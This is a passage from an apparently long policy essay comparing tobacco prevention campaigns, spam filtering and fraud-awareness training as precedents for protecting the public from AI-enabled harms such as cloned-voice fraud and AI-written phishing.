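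Surveys like these can't show whether an advertisement changed a teenager's mind or whether teenagers who were already tempted by smoking remembered different advertisements. Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, partly addressed this problem by surveying the same students three times between 2000 and 2002. Among students who initially didn't intend to smoke soon, those who remembered frequently seeing "Think. Don't Smoke" had 76 per cent higher odds of later intending to, but they were no more likely to have started. Students at low risk of smoking developed some healthier attitudes. The campaign therefore seems to have failed to prevent smoking, but the evidence that it encouraged smoking is weaker.

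Philip Morris's advertisements may also have improved the tobacco industry's image. *Sustaining truth*, which draws on eight surveys of 35,074 young people over three years, found that those who had seen the advertisements thought better of the industry.

Tobacco companies also paid for advertisements urging parents to talk to their children about smoking. In *Effect of televised, tobacco company-funded advertising*, Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues (2006) matched television ratings from 75 media markets with school surveys of 103,172 students, controlling for local tobacco policies and other anti-smoking advertising. The companies' advertisements aimed at young people made little difference. Among students in the tenth and twelfth grades, however, each additional viewing of a parent advertisement over four months was associated with 12 per cent higher odds of having smoked in the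 past month. If 20 per cent of students smoked to begin with, this would raise the figure to about 22 per cent. Students in these grades with greater exposure also tended to think smoking less harmful and approve of it more. Older teenagers may react badly to seeing a company coach their parents, but the study could not rule out unmeasured differences between the markets.

HealthDay's *Big Tobacco's Anti-Smoking Ads Boost Teen Smoking* reports that Carolyn Levy, the director of Philip Morris's youth programmes, admitted at a trial that the programmes aimed to delay smoking until age 18. Public health campaigns are meant to keep people from ever starting.

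### What "truth" achieved

The evidence for "truth" is much better, though it also has weaknesses. The campaign's advertisements reached some parts of the United States far more than others, and in 2005 Farrelly and colleagues used this variation to estimate the advertisements' effect. They measured exposure in gross rating points, the percentage of an audience reached multiplied by the number of times each person is reached, so reaching 60 per cent of teenagers five times each makes 300 points. They then compared the points for each of 210 television markets with the results of an annual survey of about 50,000 school students, controlling for cigarette prices, state spending on tobacco control, income and education.

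According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates prevention programmes, the share of students who smoked fell by 7.3 percentage points to 18.0 per cent between 1999 and 2002. The researchers estimated that without the "truth" campaign it would have fallen by 5.7 points to 19.6 per cent. The campaign therefore accounted for about 22 per cent of the decline, or roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers.

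CrimeSolutions rates the programme "promising" but advises some caution, because school programmes and local laws were changing at the same time. In the most direct test of "truth", researchers picked seven communities, most of which had received little "truth" advertising, and randomly assigned some of them to get more. Davis and colleagues report that the extra advertisements raised awareness only modestly and produced no significant difference in smoking between communities. The team then compared individual students. Those who often recalled seeing "truth" advertisements had 25 per cent lower odds of having started to smoke than those who rarely did. But fewer than half of the original 34,740 students completed all three surveys, and the comparison relies on their own memory of the advertisements.

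Later campaigns seem to have had similar results. In *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths*, Farrelly, Duke and colleagues (2017) followed 5,185 young people during a US Food and Drug Administration campaign and found that those who saw more of it were less likely to start smoking. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns* found no effect on young adults one or two years later. It suggests that the benefit may fade, or that advertisements for schoolchildren work less well on 19- and 20-year-olds.

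Together, these studies make it likely that a good campaign prevents some smoking. Tobacco industry money paid for "truth" as well as "Think. Don't Smoke", because the 1998 settlement created and financed the foundation. But the companies had no say in the content of "truth". In 2002 the foundation's board consisted of governors, state legislators, attorneys general, medical and public health experts and a student, and Washington's attorney general chaired it. The foundation's staff helped to write several of the favourable evaluations, so those were less independent.

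Industry funding doesn't have to ruin a course. When an AI developer pays for lessons in AI literacy, as Microsoft and OpenAI have done, who writes the lessons and how the funder measures success matter more than where the money comes from. A company that counts how many people fall for a scam after the course is checking whether the lessons worked, which Philip Morris apparently never did.

### What reduced smoking

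The share of American adults who smoke fell from 26 per cent in 1993 to 14 per cent in 2015. Researchers have tried to estimate how much each policy contributed using SimSmoke, a computer model that follows the population year by year as people start smoking, quit, relapse and die. In the model, each policy lowers smoking by a percentage taken from earlier research, and when several policies apply, each percentage is applied to the smoking that remains after the others. Levy, Yuan and Li used the following values for cigarettes.

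| Policy | Assumed immediate cut in smoking |
|---|---|
| Ban on smoking in workplaces | 6% |
| Bans in restaurants, bars and other public places | About 4% together |
| Heavily publicised media campaign | 6.5% |
| Comprehensive ban on marketing | 5% |
| Full range of help with quitting | 5.2% |
| Large graphic warnings | 4% |
| Small text warnings | 1% |
| 10% rise in price | 4% under age 18, 1% from 35 to 64 |

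Levy and colleagues estimate that the policies introduced between 1993 and 2017 cut cigarette smoking by about 35 per cent, and that tax increases had the largest effect. *Computational Models Used to Assess US Tobacco*, a review of 40 modelling studies, found that the effect of taxation was the most robust.

The table shows that, in the model, a strong education campaign has a larger effect than a workplace smoking ban. Among smokers aged 35 to 64, a price rise would have to be at least 65 per cent to match the campaign. But a government can raise a tobacco tax repeatedly, and the tax affects every smoker who buys a pack, including those who never see the campaign.

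SimSmoke's figures depend on the studies behind them and can't independently prove that campaigns work, because the modellers enter the size of the effect themselves. It also measures campaigns by total state spending on tobacco control, only part of which goes on advertising. Its forecasts overestimated the fall in smoking before 2002 and underestimated it after 2011.

In an earlier run of SimSmoke, covering 1965 to 2014, education accounts for a much larger share of the reduction in smoking. Higher prices had reduced adult smoking by an estimated 24 per cent by 2014, and the Fairness Doctrine had reduced it by the same amount. Under this broadcasting rule, from 1967, stations that carried cigarette advertisements had to give free airtime to messages against smoking. The estimated reductions from smoke-free laws, treatment and spending on tobacco control were each between 3 and 5.5 per cent.

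If that estimate is even roughly right, a few years of public education were among the most effective measures ever taken against smoking, though the model counts someone who quit in 1968 for decades afterwards. The circumstances were also unusual. Many viewers were hearing the case against cigarettes in detail for the first time, on a handful of channels that nearly everybody watched. Broadcasters carried the messages because a regulator forced them to. Most of the messages disappeared after 1970, when the ban on cigarette advertising removed the stations' obligation to answer it.

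Tobacco control combined public education with regulation. By the time the "truth" anti-smoking campaign was on television, cigarette taxes were rising and smoke-free laws were spreading, and all three seem to have helped reduce smoking.

### Whether education displaces regulation

Philip Morris hoped that its youth programmes would lead to fewer tobacco laws. It may have been wrong, since governments later passed many. But governments might have acted sooner without the programmes, and there is no way to know whether they would have.

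The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein think the danger of focusing on individuals is general. *The i-frame and the s-frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2022) separates policies that try to change individuals' behaviour within a given system (the i-frame) from policies that change the system itself, such as taxes and regulation (the s-frame). Both researchers had spent much of their careers on the i-frame, which they now call a mistake with "disappointingly modest" results. They worry more that this work has drawn attention and support away from changes to the system. They add that companies opposed to regulation have long promoted the individual view for this reason.

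The best-known experiments on the question concern climate policy. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein asked people whether they would support a tax on carbon emissions. Some participants could also choose a nudge (a small change in how a choice is presented) that would sign households up for green energy unless they opted out. Across six experiments, including one with people involved in policymaking, support for the tax was lower when the nudge was available. The researchers concluded that the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem without much cost. When they explained how little the nudge would achieve and played down the cost of the tax, the effect went away, and people still liked the nudge.

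The green-energy experiments are weaker evidence about education than they first appear, because a green-energy default doesn't teach people anything. Like a bank's payment hold, it works even for people who do nothing. The experiments therefore show that a cheap measure can draw support away from an expensive one, regardless of who has to act. By the same logic, an institutional defence could weaken support for controls at the source.

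*Costly Distractions* (2023), a later paper by Hagmann, Yi-tsen Liao, Chater and Loewenstein, comes closer. Participants read about either measures aimed at individuals, such as awareness campaigns, or taxes and mandates. Those who read about individual measures were more inclined to suggest similar ones and to hold individuals responsible for solving the problem. In a second experiment, they were also more likely to donate to an organisation that educates people than to one seeking reform. The topics included climate, public health and retirement savings, so the effect isn't confined to carbon taxes. The paper is not an independent replication, because Hagmann and Loewenstein had run the original experiments and two of the four researchers had already argued publicly for the conclusion.

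By contrast, Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber found in *Moderating spillover* (2021) that drawing attention to people's own green behaviour rarely reduced their support for climate policy and sometimes increased it. They did not offer participants the same choice between a nudge and a tax, so this isn't a failed replication. Someone who has started cycling to work may well want the government to do more about emissions, but hearing that a free measure will take care of the problem gives people less reason to want that.

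The risk of displacement therefore seems to depend on how a company or government presents the education. It is greatest when a lobbyist offers a course in place of a law. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein propose the simple remedy of telling people how small the effect is. A developer that paid for a course on cloned voices could publish the share of people the course protected, and legislators could then judge what else was needed.

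### Where the comparison with AI fails

The tobacco precedent applies to AI most easily in how the companies behaved, though cigarettes themselves are a poor model for AI. Any firm facing regulation has some reason to prefer informing the public to being regulated. By 2026, however, OpenAI had endorsed several laws that would bind it, while Philip Morris judged its youth programmes by how many laws they prevented.

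Informed choice is a bad argument for cigarettes because nicotine is addictive and most smokers start young. A warning does little for a 40-year-old who started at 15 and can't stop. Most people can stop using an AI product that works badly, although some become very attached to companion chatbots. A lawyer who knows that chatbots invent cases, but files a case from one without checking that it exists, has made a freer choice than most smokers did. For harms of this kind, informed choice is a better argument for AI developers than it was for the tobacco industry.

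The comparison with tobacco is much weaker for many other AI harms. Smoking mainly injures the smoker, and governments have banned it in workplaces and bars, where it also injures other people, without waiting for smokers to agree. But a warning on a voice-cloning site would have informed only the caller who deceived Deborah Del Mastro. Like the states that sued tobacco companies in the 1990s, she faced costs from a product she had not chosen to use.

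Cigarettes are also a single product, and the advice about them, "don't smoke", is easy to remember and has stayed the same for sixty years. There is no equally simple rule for AI, which can write a student's essay, a doctor's notes or a criminal's email, and advice about spotting fakes may fail once the fakes improve. The success of "truth" is therefore weak evidence that a campaign could teach people to recognise a cloned voice.

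Taxes worked against smoking partly because smoking has so few benefits that almost any reduction is an improvement. A tax on all AI use would discourage hospitals from using it as well as fraudsters. Rules aimed at a particular danger, such as a consent check for voice cloning, would avoid that problem, but their effect can't be estimated from data on cigarette prices.

Tobacco regulators could return to the same few manufacturers every year with a higher tax or a larger label, because smokers have to keep buying cigarettes. Smugglers evade some of the tax, but they still have to obtain and move each carton. Copying an open-weight model costs almost nothing, and once people have downloaded it, there may be no seller to regulate.

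## User vigilance, filtering and the spam precedent

Junk e-mail is a closer precedent for AI misuse than smoking is. Spammers were numerous and hard to find, sending a message cost them almost nothing, and recipients had not chosen to receive it. The first remedies relied on recipients to protect themselves, but most of the measures that later kept spam out of inboxes came from mail providers, network operators and payment companies.

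### Advice and opting out

In the early 2000s, internet providers and consumer groups told people to keep their email addresses off public web pages and never to reply to spam or buy anything advertised in it. Many also warned against clicking "unsubscribe", because a click confirmed that somebody was reading the emails.

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, the first US federal law on commercial e-mail, relied on recipients to opt out. Businesses could e-mail people without their prior consent if the message was not deceptive, gave a postal address and offered a working way to opt out. They had ten business days to honour an opt-out request. Like the cigarette labelling laws, the Act overrode stricter state rules, including a California law that would have required consent first.

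Opting out took a separate request for each sender. Honest firms mostly had reason to honor these requests, but criminals who hid their identity by sending spam through other people's computers did not. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) cites an industry estimate that by 2008 spammers were sending more than 120 billion messages a day.

### One sale in 12 million messages

Kanich and colleagues wanted to know how spam could be profitable when hardly anyone admitted to buying anything through it. They infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and changed the links in some of the spam it was already sending. Anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy. Over 26 days, almost 350 million messages led to 28 attempted purchases, roughly one per 12 million messages. These purchases would have brought in $2,731.88.

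A spammer's profit is N × (r × m − c), where N is the number of messages, r the share that lead to a sale, m the spammer's income per sale and c the cost of sending one message. Spammers usually worked on commission, so suppose they kept half of the $2,731.88. Suppose sending a million messages cost them 10 cents, and an awareness campaign then persuaded half of the buyers to stop buying.

| | Messages | Sales | Spammer's income | Sending cost | Profit |
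|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 350 million | 28 | $1,366 | $35 | $1,331 |
| Half the buyers stop | 350 million | 14 | $683 | $35 | $648 |
| The spammer doubles the volume | 700 million | 28 | $1,366 | $70 | $1,296 |

The spammer recovers nearly all the lost profit by spending another $35. People who have learned to ignore the offer are safe from the dubious pills, but everyone now receives it twice as often. An education campaign that reaches only some people can therefore leave total sales unchanged and concentrate them among the people it missed.

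This depends on sending being almost free. Kanich and colleagues put the retail price of spam delivery at a little under $80 per million messages. At that price, sending the 350 million messages would have cost more than $25,000, and the spam campaign would have lost a great deal of money. They suspect that Storm's operators avoided paying it by advertising the pharmacy themselves. On the table's assumptions, the spam campaign breaks even at a sending cost of about $3.90 per million, or $1.95 once half the buyers have stopped buying. If sending costs between $1.95 and $3.90 per million, the awareness campaign would put the spammer out of business. Vigilance therefore does more good after someone else has made sending expensive. Doubling the volume may also bring in less than double the sales if the same people keep getting the same offer.

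The figure of one in 12 million also does not measure how careful people were, because filters had removed much of the spam before anyone could read it. Education may have helped a little. Among the countries that Storm targeted most, the United States had the lowest response rate. Kanich and colleagues think differences between countries mostly reflect the quality of filtering and what users have learned about spam, but they cannot separate the two effects with their data.

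People who refuse to buy from spammers still have to deal with spam. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is roughly $100 of cost to other people for each dollar of revenue. The ratio would be higher if the cost estimate were also worldwide, or if companies had not already spent heavily on keeping spam out.

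### The measures that worked

Statistical filters learn from mail that people have already sorted. If a phrase appears in 20 per cent of spam and 0.1 per cent of wanted mail, and half of all mail is spam, a new message containing the phrase is about 99.5 per cent likely to be spam. A filter combines many such clues. Only a few users need to press the "report spam" button, because a provider can use their reports to protect millions of others.

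When Kanich and colleagues had the Storm botnet send its pharmacy spam to test accounts, about one message in 14,600 reached a Gmail inbox, one in 58,000 reached a Yahoo inbox and none reached a Hotmail inbox. These figures come from one campaign, so they aren't enough to rank the providers. Spammers had already responded to filters by automatically varying the wording of each message and sending more messages.

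Blocklists filter mail by the sender's machine instead of the message. Their operators record internet addresses that send mail to spam traps, which are mailboxes no real person uses, and a mail server can refuse anything from those addresses. Of 40,864 Storm machines, 81 per cent appeared on one such list at some point. Those listed after they started spamming were typically added within an hour and a half. After that, delivery became harder at most of the mail domains that Storm targeted, though many small domains seemed to have no effective protection. Internet access providers could also stop a hijacked home computer from sending spam by blocking the usual channel for mail between servers. A new Storm machine first tested that channel by trying to reach a large mail provider, and it sent no spam if the channel was blocked.

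E-mail originally let anyone write any address in the "from" line. Three sender authentication standards now make this harder. SPF lets a domain's owner publish a list of servers that may send its mail, and DKIM adds a cryptographic signature. DMARC lets the owner tell receiving servers what to do with a message that passes neither check for the domain the reader sees. Authentication identifies a domain but does not show that its owner is honest. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) describes a message from August 2026 that imitated a Romanian bank and carried a valid signature from a domain unrelated to the bank.

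Network operators achieved the most sudden drop in spam. In November 2008, the *Washington Post* showed two internet providers its findings about their customer McColo, a hosting firm whose servers controlled several large botnets. Both cut McColo off. Spamhaus, which compiles blocklists, saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60 per cent. Other reports ranged from 5 to 90 per cent, and Spamhaus thinks the low figures probably came from networks that counted only the spam its lists had let through. McColo reconnected for a few hours through another operator, Telia, and the botnets resumed sending spam until Telia disconnected McColo.

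Spam volumes began to rise again after two weeks and were back at their old level after four months, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009) reports research by Richard Clayton of Cambridge, who found that some recipients had hardly noticed the drop and that some ways of detecting spam worked less well afterwards. Perhaps the spam that disappeared had been the easiest to catch.

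Spammers found it harder to replace their banks than their servers. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) builds on a 2011 finding by several of the same researchers that three banks handled payments for the sites behind more than 95 per cent of the spam they studied. A spammer could replace a suspended domain name within minutes for a few dollars, but one who lost a bank could spend weeks looking for another and forfeit hundreds of thousands of dollars that the bank had held back to cover refunds.

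Brand owners began making test purchases and sending the evidence to card networks such as Visa, which traced the seller's bank and threatened it with fines. McCoy and colleagues document that card sales of counterfeit software collapsed. Online pharmacies suffered less because the campaign against them was less careful. Even so, some of the programmes that paid spammers to advertise closed, and others turned to riskier ways of taking money.

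In February 2024, Google and Yahoo tightened their requirements for bulk senders, which Google defines as those sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses. These senders must authenticate their mail, let people leave marketing lists with one click, and keep spam complaints below 0.3 per cent. Recipients still have to opt out, as they did under CAN-SPAM, but a sender who ignores them now risks losing access to Gmail inboxes. The rules also show how much power an institutional defence can give to the institution, since two companies set terms for large senders worldwide without a vote in any legislature.

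### Who was in a position to act

Intermediaries such as e-mail providers did most of the work of filtering spam, rather than the public or the people who made e-mail software, because spam had to pass through them and they saw so much of it. A recipient can learn very little from one odd message about pills, but a provider that sees the same link arrive in 50,000 mailboxes within a minute has good evidence of spam and can filter it for all its users at once.

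Companies that could see spam traffic did not always act to stop it. Mail providers had a reason to, since they would lose customers if inboxes filled with junk, and they also had to carry and store it. The companies that connected McColo to the internet had been earning money from it and acted after journalists confronted them. Banks earned fees from sales of goods advertised by spam until card networks threatened fines. Whether society will filter out a harm may therefore depend on what the organisations able to filter it would lose by doing nothing.

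### AI-written spam

Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* that by April 2025 language models were writing at least 51 per cent of spam and about 14 per cent of business e-mail compromise attacks, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to get money. They tested three detection methods on mail from before ChatGPT, which people had almost certainly written, and then applied them to later messages. Columbia Engineering quotes Hao as saying that attackers mainly use AI to improve their language and have not changed their strategy, though cleaner writing makes spam harder to detect. Hao's adviser, Asaf Cidon, told TechRepublic (*AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*) that AI-generated spam need not concern anyone for now, as long as it remains text.

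The study covered only messages that the security company Barracuda had already detected. It shows that AI-written spam is common, but it cannot show how much of it gets past filters.

Recent filter tests are reassuring about bulk mail. In September 2026, Răileanu and Luca found that one product, from Bitdefender, caught 99.994 per cent of spam and 99.970 per cent of phishing without blocking any legitimate mail. Their test does not separate AI-written messages from others. But if half the spam was AI-written, Bitdefender missed at most 0.012 per cent of the AI-written spam, even if every spam message it missed was AI-written. Half the products in the test took part privately and their results remain unpublished, so the public results may make the industry's filters look better than they are.

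Filters may do worse against messages written for one person. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) cites a detector that was trained only on older phishing and ordinary mail and had an F1 score of 91 per cent on 333 AI-written messages of this kind. F1 combines the share of phishing that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The score leaves much more room for error than Bitdefender's catch rate, although the two are not directly comparable and 333 messages is a small sample.

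AI also makes spam easier to personalise. Criminals used to choose between sending one crude message to millions of people and spending time on a convincing message to one. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes an experiment with 7,700 people in which a program searched the web for details about each person and wrote that person an e-mail. Almost three times as many people clicked as with generic phishing, and the personalisation cost very little. If training halved everyone's clicks and personalisation then tripled them, attackers would get one and a half times as many clicks as before from the same number of messages.

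Personalisation reduces the repetition that filters rely on, and attackers can automate their response to being blocked. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a $6,000 kit that tests messages against spam filters and rewrites them until they get through. Mail providers still have evidence besides the wording, such as the age of a domain, where a link leads and how other recipients react. Criminals can rewrite an e-mail for almost nothing, but they still need somewhere to send it from and a way to collect the money.

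### Harms with and without an intermediary

The spam precedent supports adaptation for AI harms that have to pass through an organisation able to recognise and stop them. Some harms do, but others can be stopped only by the developer, or by no organisation at all.

| AI harm | Who sees many cases | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Mass phishing by e-mail | Mail providers | Delivery |
| Cloned-voice fraud | Phone networks, banks and wire services | The call or the payment |
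| Deepfakes posted in public | Social media platforms | Circulation |
| Orders of DNA for a pathogen | Gene-synthesis companies | Shipment |
| Harmful replies from a hosted chatbot | The chatbot's developer | The reply |
| Abusive images made and kept on a home computer | Nobody | Nothing |

Each intermediary in a cloned-voice fraud sees only part of it. A phone company can detect a number that makes thousands of short calls, but it does not normally listen to them, and the call to Deborah Del Mastro may have looked ordinary. The firms that wired her money could see the payments but had not heard the threats. When scammers move to encrypted messaging apps, the apps' operators cannot filter messages by their text and have to rely on user reports and sending patterns.

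The developer of a hosted chatbot is both the toolmaker and the intermediary, so under the spam precedent the work falls to the developer. The same is true when criminals use a hosted model to write phishing messages, since its developer can look for accounts that request thousands of variations on one fake invoice.

Once someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no organisation sees what they ask it to do. A mail service, bank or DNA supplier may still catch misuse that has to go through it. Otherwise, the remaining options are controls before the weights are released, the law afterwards, and whatever victims can do for themselves.

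Even a good intermediary may not filter well enough to prevent the worst harms. Gmail could let through one Storm spam message in 14,600 because the usual result was brief annoyance, but a gene-synthesis company with the same error rate might ship an order that starts a pandemic. Screening orders therefore can't replace the models' own safeguards.

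## Fraud awareness, security training and who pays for losses

Filters stop most junk e-mail, but some fraud still reaches people, who have to recognise it or lose money. Employers, banks and governments have spent more than twenty years teaching people to recognise fraud, and researchers have tested this training in large randomised trials. This makes fraud awareness the closest precedent for asking the public to protect itself against AI.

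### The cost of being careful

People who ignore security advice may be making a sensible choice, as the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009). Following the advice takes everyone some effort every day, but it helps only the few who would otherwise become victims. As with Hand's test for negligence, the advice is worth following only if the effort is less than the expected loss it prevents. Suppose an attack hits 1 per cent of users a year and each victim spends ten hours sorting it out. Precautions that take every user more than about one second a day would then use up more time than the attack.

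Herley put American phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. At the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, that pays for less than three minutes of a person's time. If each adult spent a minute a day reading web addresses carefully, their time would be worth $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage, or 265 times the losses. Banks refunded most victims, so many customers had nothing to gain from the effort.

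The advice kept growing, too. People first learned to distrust web addresses made of numbers. Criminals then registered misspelled names, such as "paypa1" with the numeral 1 as its last character, and later put a bank's real address at the front of a longer one they controlled. Each trick required a new lesson, as cloned voices do now. By 2009 the US government's list for home users had 51 tips, each leading to at least a page of text.

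Herley's calculations depend on losses being small, and reported losses are now much larger. For 2024, the FTC recorded $12.5 billion in consumer fraud losses, and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $16.6 billion in internet crime losses. The two totals overlap, so they can't be added together, and both leave out victims who never report. The OECD cites a much larger estimate from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, that consumers lost $442 billion in 2025.

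With Herley's population figure and his higher wage, the FTC's total comes to $69 per adult a year, the value of 47 seconds of an adult's time each day. A minute of daily vigilance would still cost more than it could save, even if it stopped all the reported fraud. But a one-hour lesson each year would pay for itself if it cut losses by about a fifth.

Neither agency's 2024 total shows how much of the fraud involved AI, and any such count would be unreliable. Deborah Del Mastro learned that the voice was fake because her daughter answered the phone at work. Someone who sends money to a fake investment adviser may never find out whether a person or a program wrote the messages. Counting the complaints that mention AI would miss such victims and include people who blamed AI when the impersonator was human.

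### Phishing training at work

Many employers send their staff fake phishing e-mails and show a training page to anyone who falls for one. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, tested this at a company with 56,000 employees. Over 15 months, more than 14,000 of them received eight fake e-mails each, and a random half saw a training page whenever they did something dangerous, such as entering a password. The trained half went on to take 2,730 dangerous actions, compared with 2,155 in the untrained half.

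The training page may have given people false confidence. In a later survey, 43 per cent of the employees who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. Reading it was voluntary, so the trial doesn't show what compulsory training would do.

Warnings on the e-mails worked much better. Staff who saw no warning took 2,994 dangerous actions, and those who saw a short warning that the e-mail looked suspicious took 998. A longer warning that gave reasons did no better. But the company put these warnings only on its fake phishing e-mails, so they were never false alarms. Herley had found that browser warnings about security certificates were almost always false alarms, and that users had learned to click past them. A real mail filter would raise some false alarms, so its warnings would probably help less than those in the trial.

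The largest hospital trial was better designed to measure the effect of training. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent simulated phishing e-mails to about 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months in 2023 and randomly assigned them to five groups. After clicking a bad link, one group saw only an error page. The other four saw either a static page or an interactive exercise, with training that was either general or specific to the e-mail that had fooled them. The trained groups' average failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's.

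The choice of e-mail mattered far more than the training:

| Subject of the fake e-mail | Untrained staff who clicked | Range across the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

The hospital also required all staff to take a general security course every year. People who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before.

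This is partly because few people looked at the training. Between 37 and 51 per cent of sessions ended at once, depending on the format, and staff completed only 24 per cent. Those who completed an interactive exercise were 19 per cent less likely to click later, but people who finish an optional exercise may be more careful to begin with. Static pages had no such benefit, even for those who finished them.

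Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, studied mandatory training at an American financial technology firm. Staff had to take either a lecture with a quiz or the same lecture followed by interactive exercises. Each of the 12,511 participants then received one fake phishing e-mail. Training made no significant difference to how often people clicked or reported the e-mails, but click rates rose from 7 per cent for e-mails that were easy to recognise as phishing to 15 per cent for hard ones.

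The paper's title overstates its evidence. Only 462 people went without training, because the firm had to train nearly everyone to comply with regulations. If about 10 per cent of people click, the margin of error for a group that small is nearly three percentage points, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit as large as the hospital's. The comparison between the two courses is more reliable because each had about 6,000 people, and it suggests that the exercises added little.

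A small improvement from training protects an employer less than it protects a family. Across the ten e-mails in the hospital trial, an average of roughly 14 per cent of untrained staff and 12 per cent of trained staff clicked. An attacker who writes to ten employees needs only one to click. If the employees decide independently, training lowers the attacker's chance of success from about 77 per cent to 72 per cent. When a scammer calls one household, the household gets the full benefit of any improvement in its judgement.

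Employees protected their companies better by reporting suspicious e-mails. Lain and colleagues gave staff a reporting button, and estimated that if a phishing campaign reached 100 people in a firm of 1,000, someone would probably report it within five minutes. In the last five months of the study, reports from staff identified 252 real campaigns. Rozema and Davis found that in 36 to 55 per cent of their comparisons, somebody reported the e-mail before anybody clicked on it. One employee's report can protect everyone else, but only if the company has people or software ready to act on it.

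### Knowing and doing

The research as a whole is more favourable to training than the three workplace trials are. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined 69 studies and found an average benefit of 0.75 standard deviations, which is large for an educational programme. The benefit was 1.02 for attitudes and knowledge, but 0.36 for behaviour (95 per cent confidence interval −0.09 to 0.80).

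Prümmer and colleagues' interval includes both no benefit and a large one, so it doesn't establish their conclusion that current training is clearly unable to change behaviour. It does show that a good quiz score is poor evidence of safety. Prümmer told Cybersecurity Dive that the field had become very good at changing what comes before behaviour, but not behaviour itself.

Differences in attention probably explain some of the gap between laboratory and office results. Ho and colleagues mention a laboratory study in which volunteers spent 15 minutes on the training, while half of the hospital's sessions ended within ten seconds. A course that works on volunteers may therefore do very little for people with other work to finish.

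The content of the training may also matter. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment by Jensen, Dinger, Wright and Thatcher that compared further training in the rules for spotting phishing with training in mindfulness techniques. Ten days later, participants received a fake request for their university passwords. Those trained in mindfulness were less likely to fall for it than those trained in the rules or those in an untrained group.

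### Lessons that worked

A three-minute lesson can make people much more sceptical of fraudulent investments, at least for a while. Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) tested such lessons on about 2,000 American adults in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* They showed some participants, chosen at random, a video or a text on five sales tricks, such as promising enormous returns or claiming the offer was about to end. Participants then rated how likely they would be to invest in each of several offers, from 1 to 10.

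| | Fraudulent offers | Legitimate offer |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 5.41 | 5.14 |
| Text | 3.03 | 4.51 |
| Video | 3.21 | 4.80 |

Without the lesson, people liked the frauds slightly better than the real investment. The lesson lowered interest in the frauds by more than two points and in the real investment by much less, so it mostly taught people to tell the two apart. Six months later the benefit had disappeared, except among participants who got a reminder after three months.

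Participants in this experiment risked no money and faced no salesman on the phone. The lesson helped people with more financial knowledge the most. The text without a reminder may have backfired among those with less, because six months later they thought losses on the fraudulent offers were less likely than similar people who had received no lesson did. This fits the concern that measures relying on people's own effort can widen inequality.

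Two other trials measured real fraud, and both found a benefit. Langton, DeLiema and colleagues (2026), in *Calling All Fraud Fighters!*, worked with the US Postal Inspection Service, which intercepts payments to mail fraudsters and returns them to the senders. The trial's 2,253 participants had all just tried to pay a fraudster. Some received a series of mailings that explained scammers' persuasion tactics and encouraged them to resist and report scams, while a control group received only their returned payment. Over the next four months, the mailings cut the share who sent money to another scam by five percentage points. Langton and DeLiema (2025), in *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign*, give this as a 22 per cent relative reduction, which implies a fall from about 23 per cent to 18 per cent.

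These mailings worked on past scam victims, a mostly older group at unusually high risk, so the trial can't show whether mailings would help people who have never fallen for a scam. The postal service also had to identify the victims before it could write to them, and an awareness campaign for the general public has no list of victims to work from.

The Ugandan trial was much larger, and it tested practice instead of warnings. *Building Critical Capabilities to Combat Digital Financial Fraud* (Bird and Mazer, 2026) covered 27,162 people who kept money on their phones. In an audio game that worked on any basic phone, players followed a couple running a small business and pressed keys to choose how to answer a caller who wanted a PIN or offered a prize. They heard what happened next, and learned to stop and check through a trusted channel before acting. Six to nine months later, 5.7 per cent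 of trained users said they had lost money to fraud in the previous six months, compared with 7.1 per cent of the control group, according to GASA's *What Uganda’s IVR Trial Shows About Practice-Based Scam Prevention*.

This is a 20 per cent reduction in the number of victims. Bird and Mazer describe it as a 20 per cent reduction in money lost, which would be a different result. Text-message warnings had no measurable benefit for people who had not played the game, but the same messages led trained users to file more complaints with the regulator. Trained users also saved more through their phones, so the training did not simply frighten them away.

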